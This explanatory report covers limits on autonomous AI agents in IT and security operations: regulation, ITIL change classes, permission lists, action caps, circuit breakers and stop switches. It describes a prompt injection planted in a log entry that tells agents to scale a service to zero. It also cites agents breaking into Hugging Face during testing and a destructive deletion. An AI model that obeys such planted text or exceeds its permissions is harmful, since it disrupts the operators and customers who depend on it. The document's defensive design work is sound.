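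A system used by a cloud provider is high-risk only if it is also a safety component, which the Act defines as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The recital narrows this to systems that directly protect the physical infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

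An agent that restarts a failing web service would usually fall outside this definition, because it protects the service's availability, not the building or anyone in it. Software like AWS's DNS automation, whose failure disrupted customers for more than 14 hours, would probably not qualify even if it used AI, because the service needs it to function and the harm to people from an outage is mostly indirect. An AI system that manages a data centre's cooling is harder to classify. Its failure could damage equipment, which fits the definition, but the data centre can't run without cooling, which conflicts with the recital.

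Under the same recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, which excludes most containment software from this category. Because of the word "solely", an agent that contains attacks and also controls a data centre's fire alarms is not exempt. An agent that contains attacks and restarts web services is not exempt either, but it may still not be high-risk, because neither job is necessarily a safety function.

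### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments classify changes using ITIL, a widely used set of practices for IT service management.

| Class | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves the procedure once, in advance, because it is low-risk and well understood | Disabling the account of an employee who has left |
| Normal | Someone assesses and approves each change before it happens | Releasing a new version of a checkout program |
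| Emergency | The usual approvers, or a smaller group, decide quickly | Closing a security hole that attackers are already using |

ITIL and ISO/IEC 20000-1, the international standard for service management, are both voluntary, but a company must meet the ISO standard to be certified, and a customer can make it a condition of a contract. The standard requires a company to define its categories of change, including emergency changes, to plan how to reverse or remedy an unsuccessful change, and to test that plan where possible. It does not specify whether software may carry out the change.

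Under ITIL, an organization approves the procedure for a standard change in advance, so either a person or a program can carry it out. A playbook that disables one account, notifies the security team and records how to re-enable the account could qualify as a standard change. Steps that an LLM agent composes itself could not, because nobody has assessed them beforehand.

An agent that only chooses when to run an approved playbook falls in between. Disabling an account is a familiar procedure, and most of the risk is that the agent will choose the wrong account. The advance assessment therefore has to cover the conditions under which the agent may act and how often it misjudges them. It must also cover the number of actions, because approval to disable one account does not extend to disabling 400 within a minute, which could stop a department from working.

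A company might instead classify each of the agent's actions as an emergency change and review it afterwards. This suits rare events, but if the agent acts 50 times a night, emergency changes become the normal procedure, and a review the next morning comes too late to prevent any harm.

### A bank's agent that disables accounts at night

Suppose a bank in the EU lets an agent disable staff accounts that seem stolen. During the day an analyst approves each action, but between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. the agent acts alone. At 2:10 one morning, a faulty list of hostile addresses makes it disable 40 accounts. One belongs to a program that sends customers' payments to other banks at 3:00, so the payments don't go out. Staff arrive at 7:00 and restore the accounts by 7:30.

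| Text | Does it bind the bank? | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | Yes | It may contain attacks automatically; the bank needs recovery procedures and, if disabling accounts counts as a change, a fallback for that too |
| NIS2 | Mostly not, because DORA replaces the corresponding duties | Little |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not | The agent works solely on cybersecurity, and the Act's list of digital infrastructure does not include banking as such |
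| NIST's guidance and the joint advice on agents | No | The joint advice would have a person approve a high-impact action first |
| ISO/IEC 20000-1 | Only through certification or a contract | If the bank treats the action as a change, it needs a planned way to reverse it |

The missing approval at 2:10 was therefore probably not illegal in itself. A supervisor would have better grounds to question the bank's preparations. DORA requires automatic alerts to the staff responsible for incident response. If an alert had reached someone on call who could enable accounts, the payments might have gone out on time. If the alert waited in an inbox until 7:00, the bank would have trouble showing that it could respond quickly, which DORA also requires. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with DORA even if it bought the agent from a vendor.

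The bank may also have to report its agent's mistake. DORA's criteria for a major incident include more than two hours' downtime in a service that supports a critical function, and an effect on more than 10% of the clients who use the service. The payment service was down for four and a half hours. If it supports a critical function and the outage affected more than 10% of its clients, the bank would have to send its supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major.

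The AI Act could still apply because Annex III also lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. This category seems a poor fit if the agent only looks for stolen passwords. If it also scores employees on how likely they are to steal data, the bank has more reason to ask a lawyer whether the system is high-risk.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive lets a bank reserve the right to block a payment instrument, such as a card, for security reasons. The bank must normally tell the customer before or immediately after the block, and must unblock or replace the instrument once the reason no longer exists. The rule could also cover online banking, since the directive defines payment instruments to include agreed procedures for ordering payments. The directive is one of the few laws that expressly require someone to reverse a containment action, but it sets no deadline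 in hours.

### What no text settles

None of these rules sets a time limit for reversing a wrongful containment. SP 800-53 and DORA let organisations choose their own recovery times. Banks use DORA's two-hour figure to help determine which incidents they must report, and it is not a recovery deadline.

Recovery objectives also don't cover many false positives, because they apply to functions, not individual people. Suppose one of the 40 disabled accounts belonged to a fraud analyst on the night shift, who was locked out for five hours and 20 minutes, from 2:10 to 7:30. If her colleagues kept the fraud service running, the bank met its objective for that service however long she waited. A regulator could close this gap by requiring companies to set their own time limit for reversing each kind of automatic action and to report how often they exceed it.

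The texts also set no minimum precision for automatic containment. A single minimum would make little sense, since the threshold for acting is far higher for a login server than for a laptop. But a rule could require companies to measure their precision and justify their thresholds.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is also vague about what counts as adequate oversight. It mentions automation bias but sets no minimum time for a decision and no test of whether overseers catch mistakes, although reviewers in experiments have approved many actions they should have rejected. A company could therefore claim to have human oversight even if one analyst had to make 400 decisions a shift.

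It is also unclear whether an AI model can act as an independent approver. DORA's detailed rules require independence between "functions" but do not specify that people must perform them. A bank might therefore argue that having a second model check the first one's proposals satisfies the rule. This check would offer little protection if both models relied on the same faulty list of hostile addresses.

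## How to limit what an automated system may do

Official rules leave the organisation that runs an agent to set most of its limits. The organisation can restrict which commands the agent can run, which machines they can affect, how many machines it can change in an hour and how long each action lasts. It also has to prepare for those restrictions to fail.

### Permissions and a fixed list of actions

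As the PocketOS deletion showed, the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, regardless of its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a practitioner's year of running agents inside a company, where narrow permissions left agents working from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes do great damage. One account can't show how often either problem occurs. But the first comes mostly from too little read access and the second mostly from too much write access, so a company can reduce both by letting agents read widely and change little.

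Reading has its own danger, because an attacker can plant instructions in what the agent reads. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and works out what the infrastructure would still prevent. In one example, the attacker writes a log entry telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by reducing the checkout service to zero copies. The design has three defences:

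1. The agent that reads logs can't change anything, and passes its findings to a separate planning agent as quoted data.
2. If the planning agent proposes the reduction anyway, a gateway between the agent and its tools refuses the command because of the number zero.
3. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, Kubernetes itself rejects the request.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well this works. A fixed list of rules can also allow harmful commands. His sample rules forbid reducing a service to zero copies, but they would allow reducing a busy one from 40 copies to one. In production, a person would have to approve that command first. He acknowledges that no such rule can be used to tell whether a permitted action is wise.

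Even so, a short list of permitted actions is useful and taklittle effort to create. In the GuardedAct experiment, it accounted for more than half of the reduction in collateral damage. The list should include a way to undo each action, but an agent that can re-enable any account could re-enable an attacker's account. It is safer to let the agent reverse only its own actions.

### Grading actions and protecting systems

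*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes four levels of authority: reading only, limited and reversible changes, broader changes under monitoring, and high-impact actions that need approval, sometimes from two people. A company could assign actions to such levels by blast radius and reversal time, for example like this:

| | Effects end within an hour | Effects end within a day | Effects may be permanent |
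|---|---|---|---|
| One user | Automatic | Automatic, with a message to the user | Approval |
| One team or service | Automatic, with a call to on-call staff | Approval | Approval by two people |
| The whole company | Approval | Approval by two people | Unavailable |

The same command can appear in several cells. For example, Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* recommends revoking sessions as one of the first actions to automate, but recommends that a person approve revoking tokens across a whole organisation. The grades will be wrong if the company counts only the time an undo command takes to run, because the measured reversal time also includes the time taken to notice the mistake.

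They also go wrong for unusual machines and accounts. In Security Boulevard's example, an agent disables an administrator account that looks stolen, but a program that brings in much of the company's revenue uses that account. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of sample rules for security agents, guards against this with lists of servers and program accounts that software may not touch unless a person is involved. Like Agent-Lock's labels, these lists can be out of date. They also help an attacker who takes over a listed machine, because the software will leave it connected. Staff therefore need to respond to alerts from listed machines first.

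A list of individual machines may not show how they work together. If two login servers back each other up, the company can lose either one but not both. *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* describes a rule for a similar case in Cluster API, a tool that manages groups of Kubernetes machines. The tool won't replace a control machine if doing so would leave the cluster's central database without a majority of its members.

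### Caps on how much can change

A cap on automated actions limits the damage when many false positives share a cause, even if nobody predicted that cause. In Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings*, an administrator can limit how many computers the software may isolate in a given number of hours. No cap applies unless the administrator turns this setting on.

Cisco's *Identify Conditions to Trigger Automated Actions in Secure Endpoint* describes a limit on the number of isolations within the last 24 hours. Once the limit is reached, isolation resumes when the count falls or when staff release machines. If staff release ten wrongly isolated laptops before anyone corrects the faulty rule, the system may wrongly isolate ten more. Buyers should also check what happens to machines left unisolated because of the limit, since Cisco's automatic actions normally start only when a machine is newly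 compromised.

A Cisco customer writes in the forum thread *Isolation Issue Not IN Sync* that a limit of ten isolations saved staff from releasing several hundred computers by hand, but that it also weakens the isolation feature. LevelBlue, a security company whose software can operate Cisco's, sets a stricter limit. If an alarm lists more than one computer, LevelBlue's software isolates none of them.

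Other caps use the share of machines that look faulty. With a 40% limit, Cluster API will replace up to 10 unhealthy machines in a group of 25, but none if 11 look unhealthy. Kubernetes' *Nodes* describes a more gradual version. Kubernetes normally moves work off one unreachable machine every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone look unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in every zone looks unhealthy, it moves nothing, because the controlling software has more likely lost its own connection. A similar rule could have helped Facebook's name servers in the 2021 outage.

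These rules suit faults better than attacks. A broken machine usually does little further harm while engineers investigate, but an intruder who controls 40% of a company's computers will continue the attack.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) replaces the simple count with a budget. Each resource has a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the agent may act only if

weight of the resource ≤ ceiling − budget already used

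The software deducts the action's weight from the agent's budget before the action runs. With a ceiling of 0.2, an agent could isolate 20 laptops weighted 0.01 each, or one file server weighted 0.2, but never a login server weighted 0.9. If it delegates work to other agents, they can't exceed what remains of its budget. Unlike GuardedAct's gate, this check doesn't become more lenient when an agent adds a terrible proposal to the list. But adding the weights understates the harm of losing both servers in a pair, and the weights go out of date unless someone revises them.

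### Staged execution and circuit breakers

Staged execution applies a change to a few machines, checks their health and continues only if they pass. It works when harm appears before the next stage begins, so it is better at catching crashes than less noticeable faults such as Defender deleting shortcuts.

An agent that repeats a failing repair needs a different check. Podala Narasimha describes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person when the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, the gateway repeatedly refuses its requests, or a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. This would stop an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in the database behind it. He considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker. Cluster API lets operators limit repair attempts on control machines, but it retries forever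 if they set no limit. However, a breaker can interrupt a good repair that takes time to work, such as one that leaves a database with 20 minutes of backlog to clear.

### Containment that expires

Time-limited containment reduces the harm of a mistake that nobody notices. Check Point's *Isolate endpoint device* gives a default duration of one day.

The timer can also let a real attacker back onto the network. Suppose software isolates an infected laptop for 24 hours at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and no analyst is at work until 9 a.m. on Monday. The laptop reconnects on Saturday evening, and the malware has 39 hours on the network before an analyst arrives. Keeping the laptop isolated until Monday would have caused almost no disruption even if the alert had been false, because its owner wasn't working.

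On the earlier figures, unattended release is hard to justify for laptops at any time. If an analyst can check the laptop within three working hours, at $200 an hour, releasing it unchecked is cheaper only if the chance that it is infected is below 600 / 160,000, or about 0.4%. But the software should have isolated it only if that chance was above 1.5%. Time alone doesn't reduce the chance, so unattended release would also require something that does, such as a clean scan.

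The login server is different because isolating it wrongly costs $100,000 an hour. With an analyst three hours away, releasing the server is cheaper if the chance of an attack is below 300,000 / 800,000, or about 38%. Expiry therefore makes most sense where a long isolation is very expensive.

For laptops, the timer could alert an analyst instead of reconnecting the machine. It could also count only working hours, or relax the isolation so that the employee can use the web and email but can't reach other company computers. Some companies may prefer to renew the isolation automatically while the laptop still shows signs of infection, but this fails against malware that stays dormant until the timer runs out.

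### Stopping the agent and recovering without it

Staff should be able to stop an automated agent with one action they have rehearsed. Podala Narasimha's stop switch revokes the agent's accounts, shuts down its program, cuts its network access and ends its sessions. Revoking the accounts matters most, because it stops the agent from changing anything even if the program keeps running. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that the switch must work from outside the system, since an attacker who controls the agent also controls any check that runs on it.

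Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done, and may leave a job half finished, with old servers removed and new ones not yet running. Stopping it also removes useful automation. After AWS engineers switched off automatic failover during the October 2025 outage, it stayed off for four and a half hours, so people would have had to handle any real failure in that time. A stop switch for a containment agent should leave existing isolations in place, or it will restore access to attackers as well as legitimate users.

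Independent backups that the agent's accounts can't reach are meant to allow recovery if the agent, or an attacker using those accounts, destroys data despite other safeguards. A replica that copies every change doesn't serve this purpose because it also copies deletions. Backups can also fail if nobody has tested restoring from them.

Staff also need out-of-band access to release machines when the normal tools are down. This access often fails because it shares a hidden dependency with those tools. AWS (2021) describes an internal network that hosted monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation, so trouble there could affect staff's ability both to see a problem and to fix it. The product's own release button may also be unavailable. The Cisco customer found that the dashboard listed isolated laptops as connected and offered no button to release them. Staff had to order a new isolation and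 then cancel it, sometimes several times. Another customer sent a technician to release a laptop by hand.

A useful drill is to isolate a few real laptops, switch off the usual login service for the people taking part, and time how long they take to reconnect the machines. An attacker could also use this emergency route for reconnecting machines, so it needs its own credentials and an alarm that goes off whenever someone uses it.

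### One policy, three events

Suppose a firm with 10,000 computers gives its security agent the following authority:

- It may isolate laptops automatically, up to 20 an hour. After that it stops until a person has reviewed the situation.
- It may propose isolating a login server, but a person has to approve.
- It can't delete anything.

The number 20 matches the help desk in the earlier example, which can reconnect 20 computers an hour.

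| Event | What the agent does before review | What the policy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop has ransomware | Isolates it | Stops the attack without waiting for anyone |
| A faulty rule flags all 10,000 computers | Isolates 20 laptops | Avoids nearly 10,000 wrongful isolations |
| Fast ransomware hits 300 laptops | Isolates 20 of them | Leaves 280 infected laptops connected |

In the first event, neither the cap nor the approval rule hinders the agent. The agent can't wipe the laptop, so the evidence remains until staff have examined it.

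In the second case, the help desk can undo the damage in an hour. The login servers stay connected unless someone approves the agent's proposals to isolate them, and a reviewer is less likely to do so if the approval prompt shows that the same rule has flagged every computer in the firm. The ban on deletion keeps the faulty rule from destroying files. Making the agent wait for review also limits the damage. If the allowance renewed every hour instead, an unattended fault would isolate 160 laptops in an eight-hour night.

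In the third event, the same cap hinders the agent. When the agent reaches the cap, the second and third events can look identical, with 20 laptops isolated and more alerts arriving every second.

The earlier figures give a rough cost for the pause. Suppose the review takes 15 minutes and the $160,000 of preventable damage on each infected laptop builds up evenly over an hour. In a real attack, the pause then costs 280 × $40,000, or $11.2 million. With a cap of 300, the faulty rule would isolate another 280 laptops at $2,500 each, costing $700,000. The higher cap is better if the chance that such a burst is a real attack exceeds 0.7 / (0.7 + 11.2), or about 6%. The $11.2 million may count some damage twice, because the harm from one infected laptop includes infecting others. Halving it raises the break-even chance to only 11%.

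Having no cap is much harder to justify. If the faulty rule isolated all 9,980 remaining computers, the help desk would need about three weeks to reconnect them, at a cost of about $13,000 each, or $130 million in total. Removing the cap would be better only if the burst were at least 92% likely to be real. On these figures, the firm should keep a cap but set it well above 20.

### Easing the conflict

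A higher cap doesn't solve the problem, because ransomware on 3,000 machines would exceed a cap of 300 as well. The firm could instead use evidence that distinguishes an attack from a faulty rule. After the first 20 isolations, software could check whether the files on those laptops have become unreadable. If they have, the agent may isolate another 100 and repeat the check before continuing. The check has to use different evidence from the original rule. Asking a second LLM to review the alerts may add less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites tests in which combining programs written by five models produced less than half the reliability gain that would have been possible if their errors had been independent.

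The firm could also give each detection rule its own cap. A faulty rule could then cause at most 20 isolations, while an attack that triggers several unrelated rules could cause more. Separate caps help little if an attack triggers only one rule, or if all the rules depend on the same faulty list of malicious files.

Above the cap, the agent could switch to a milder action, such as blocking file sharing and remote logins between laptops but leaving web and email working. This would slow the spread without stopping most people's work, though files already on an infected laptop would still be lost.

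Another possibility is to speed up the review. The on-call analyst should get one prompt for the whole batch, such as "raise the limit to 300 for an hour", instead of 280 separate ones. The prompt should show how old the rule is and what the check of the first 20 found. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person define in advance an "action envelope" of what software may do at speed, limited to actions that can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate. For example, managers could agree before an incident that confirmed encryption on five laptops raises the cap automatically.

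Attackers can use up any fixed cap by setting off harmless alerts before the real attack, for example 20 alerts if the cap is 20. Giving each office its own cap would limit this, as would treating a used-up cap as an urgent alarm.

### Agents as first responders

The limits so far assume that people remain available to review what the agent can't handle, but experts disagree about how early to involve them. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer every alert first and call a person only when they are stuck. He has a commercial interest in this idea because he is building a product, polylane, on it.

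Tane argues that companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, whose attention is scarce, and so miss weak signals such as a 3% slowdown. If an agent can investigate at almost no cost, a company can run thousands of checks instead of fifty. The agent closes false alarms and attaches its reasoning. For real faults, it either applies an automatic fix or prepares a code change, with the evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject.

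Making alerts easier to investigate justifies reading more of them, but not acting on more of them. Weak signals are more often false, and a mistaken restart is just as disruptive whether an agent or a person orders it.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that an on-call agent is an extremely complex control system. He accepts that a system has to be complex to deal with many kinds of failure, and he expects agents to repair many incidents. But complexity also makes behaviour hard to predict. He worries about an incident in which the agent fails to detect that it is stuck, tries several repairs and makes things worse. People would then arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while "fighting the agents" as they continue to intervene.

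His scenario is a prediction, and his main example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He takes it as proof that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. OpenAI was testing those agents, not using them to repair services, so the incident is only indirect evidence about on-call work.

Hochstein and Tane are partly describing different designs. An agent that only prepares code changes for approval can't cause Hochstein's incident by itself, though a tired engineer might accept a bad change. Hochstein's warning applies to Tane's automatic fixes, which require letting the agent change live systems without approval.

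For those, the disagreement depends on whether agents call for help in time. To measure this, a company could take all the incidents its agent failed to resolve and count how often the agent called someone before changing anything. Little evidence of this kind has been published. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems based on language models and found only two that could change anything. Neither had undergone a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

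Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, as first responder when the automated building and testing of its software fails. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer says a colleague messaged him at 10 p.m. because about 44 tests weren't running. He asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a new feature that morning. This is the company's account of its own product, and it supports Tane's case for investigation more than his case for unattended repair, because one person noticed the problem and another asked Claude about it.

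With a circuit breaker, safety relies less on the agent recognising that it is stuck. For example, a separate program can block the agent from making further changes and call an engineer after two failed repairs. The engineer still has to be able to take over, which becomes harder as the agent handles more of the routine work. Regular drills without the agent would help.

### What record would justify each step

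Others take a position between Tane's and Hochstein's and would extend an agent's authority gradually. Security Boulevard proposes three steps, "suggest", "assist" and "execute with guardrails". A blogger who writes as tian proposes four, in which the agent first describes the incident, then proposes a repair, then carries it out after approval, and finally makes limited repairs alone. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, recommends starting with a shadow phase, in which agents receive the same information as engineers but don't apply their own fixes.

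Bilal and colleagues would have each level of autonomy specify the permitted tools, the required evidence, the checks that the agent can't bypass, and the duties for undoing changes. What counts as enough evidence is still a matter of judgement. Zhao and colleagues provide a useful scale, from tests on constructed data, through replays of past incidents and use by real staff, to controlled comparisons in production. Applied to the firm with 10,000 computers, it might give the following requirements:

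| New authority | Record that the firm should have first |
|---|---|
| Giving advice | A replay of the firm's own past incidents, including false alarms |
| Proposing actions for approval | A shadow phase in which staff reach their own conclusions before seeing the agent's |
| Isolating single laptops within a cap | Later verdicts on every proposal, measured reversal times, and a drill with a deliberately faulty rule |
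| Acting on more machines or more important ones | A comparison in which chance decides whether the agent or a person handles each suitable alert, counting both recoveries and harm |

For the shadow phase, Tane suggests giving an agent read access to the noisiest alert and having it post its findings before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often engineers reached a conclusion that the agent didn't. But engineers who have read the agent's answer may adopt it, so they should write down their own view first. The test should also include real incidents, because if 99 of 100 alerts are false, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will disagree with a perfect engineer only once.

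An automated system can easily meet the required record of correct verdicts for laptops, since the threshold for isolating one is only 1.5%. That threshold assumes that a mistaken isolation ends within about ten hours, so the reversal time deserves more attention.

Isolating a login server without approval requires alerts that are right more than 56% of the time. A firm could be 95% confident that its alerts meet this threshold if 16 of 20 proposals to isolate the server turned out to be right. The 20 proposals have to come from separate incidents, so a firm with five such incidents a year would need four years to collect them.

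No track record the firm could realistically build would justify removing the cap. To be 95% confident that mass errors happen on fewer than one day in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. By then the vendor will have replaced the model and most of the detection rules many times, and each replacement makes the earlier record less reliable as evidence about the current system.

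A firm should also be able to reduce an agent's authority. The blogger tian recommends doing so only where the agent failed, instead of banning automation after one incident. If the agent wrongly isolates a payroll server, the firm can again require approval before the agent isolates a server, but let it continue to isolate laptops. If the cause was a faulty detection rule that also covers laptops, the firm should suspend that rule for both.
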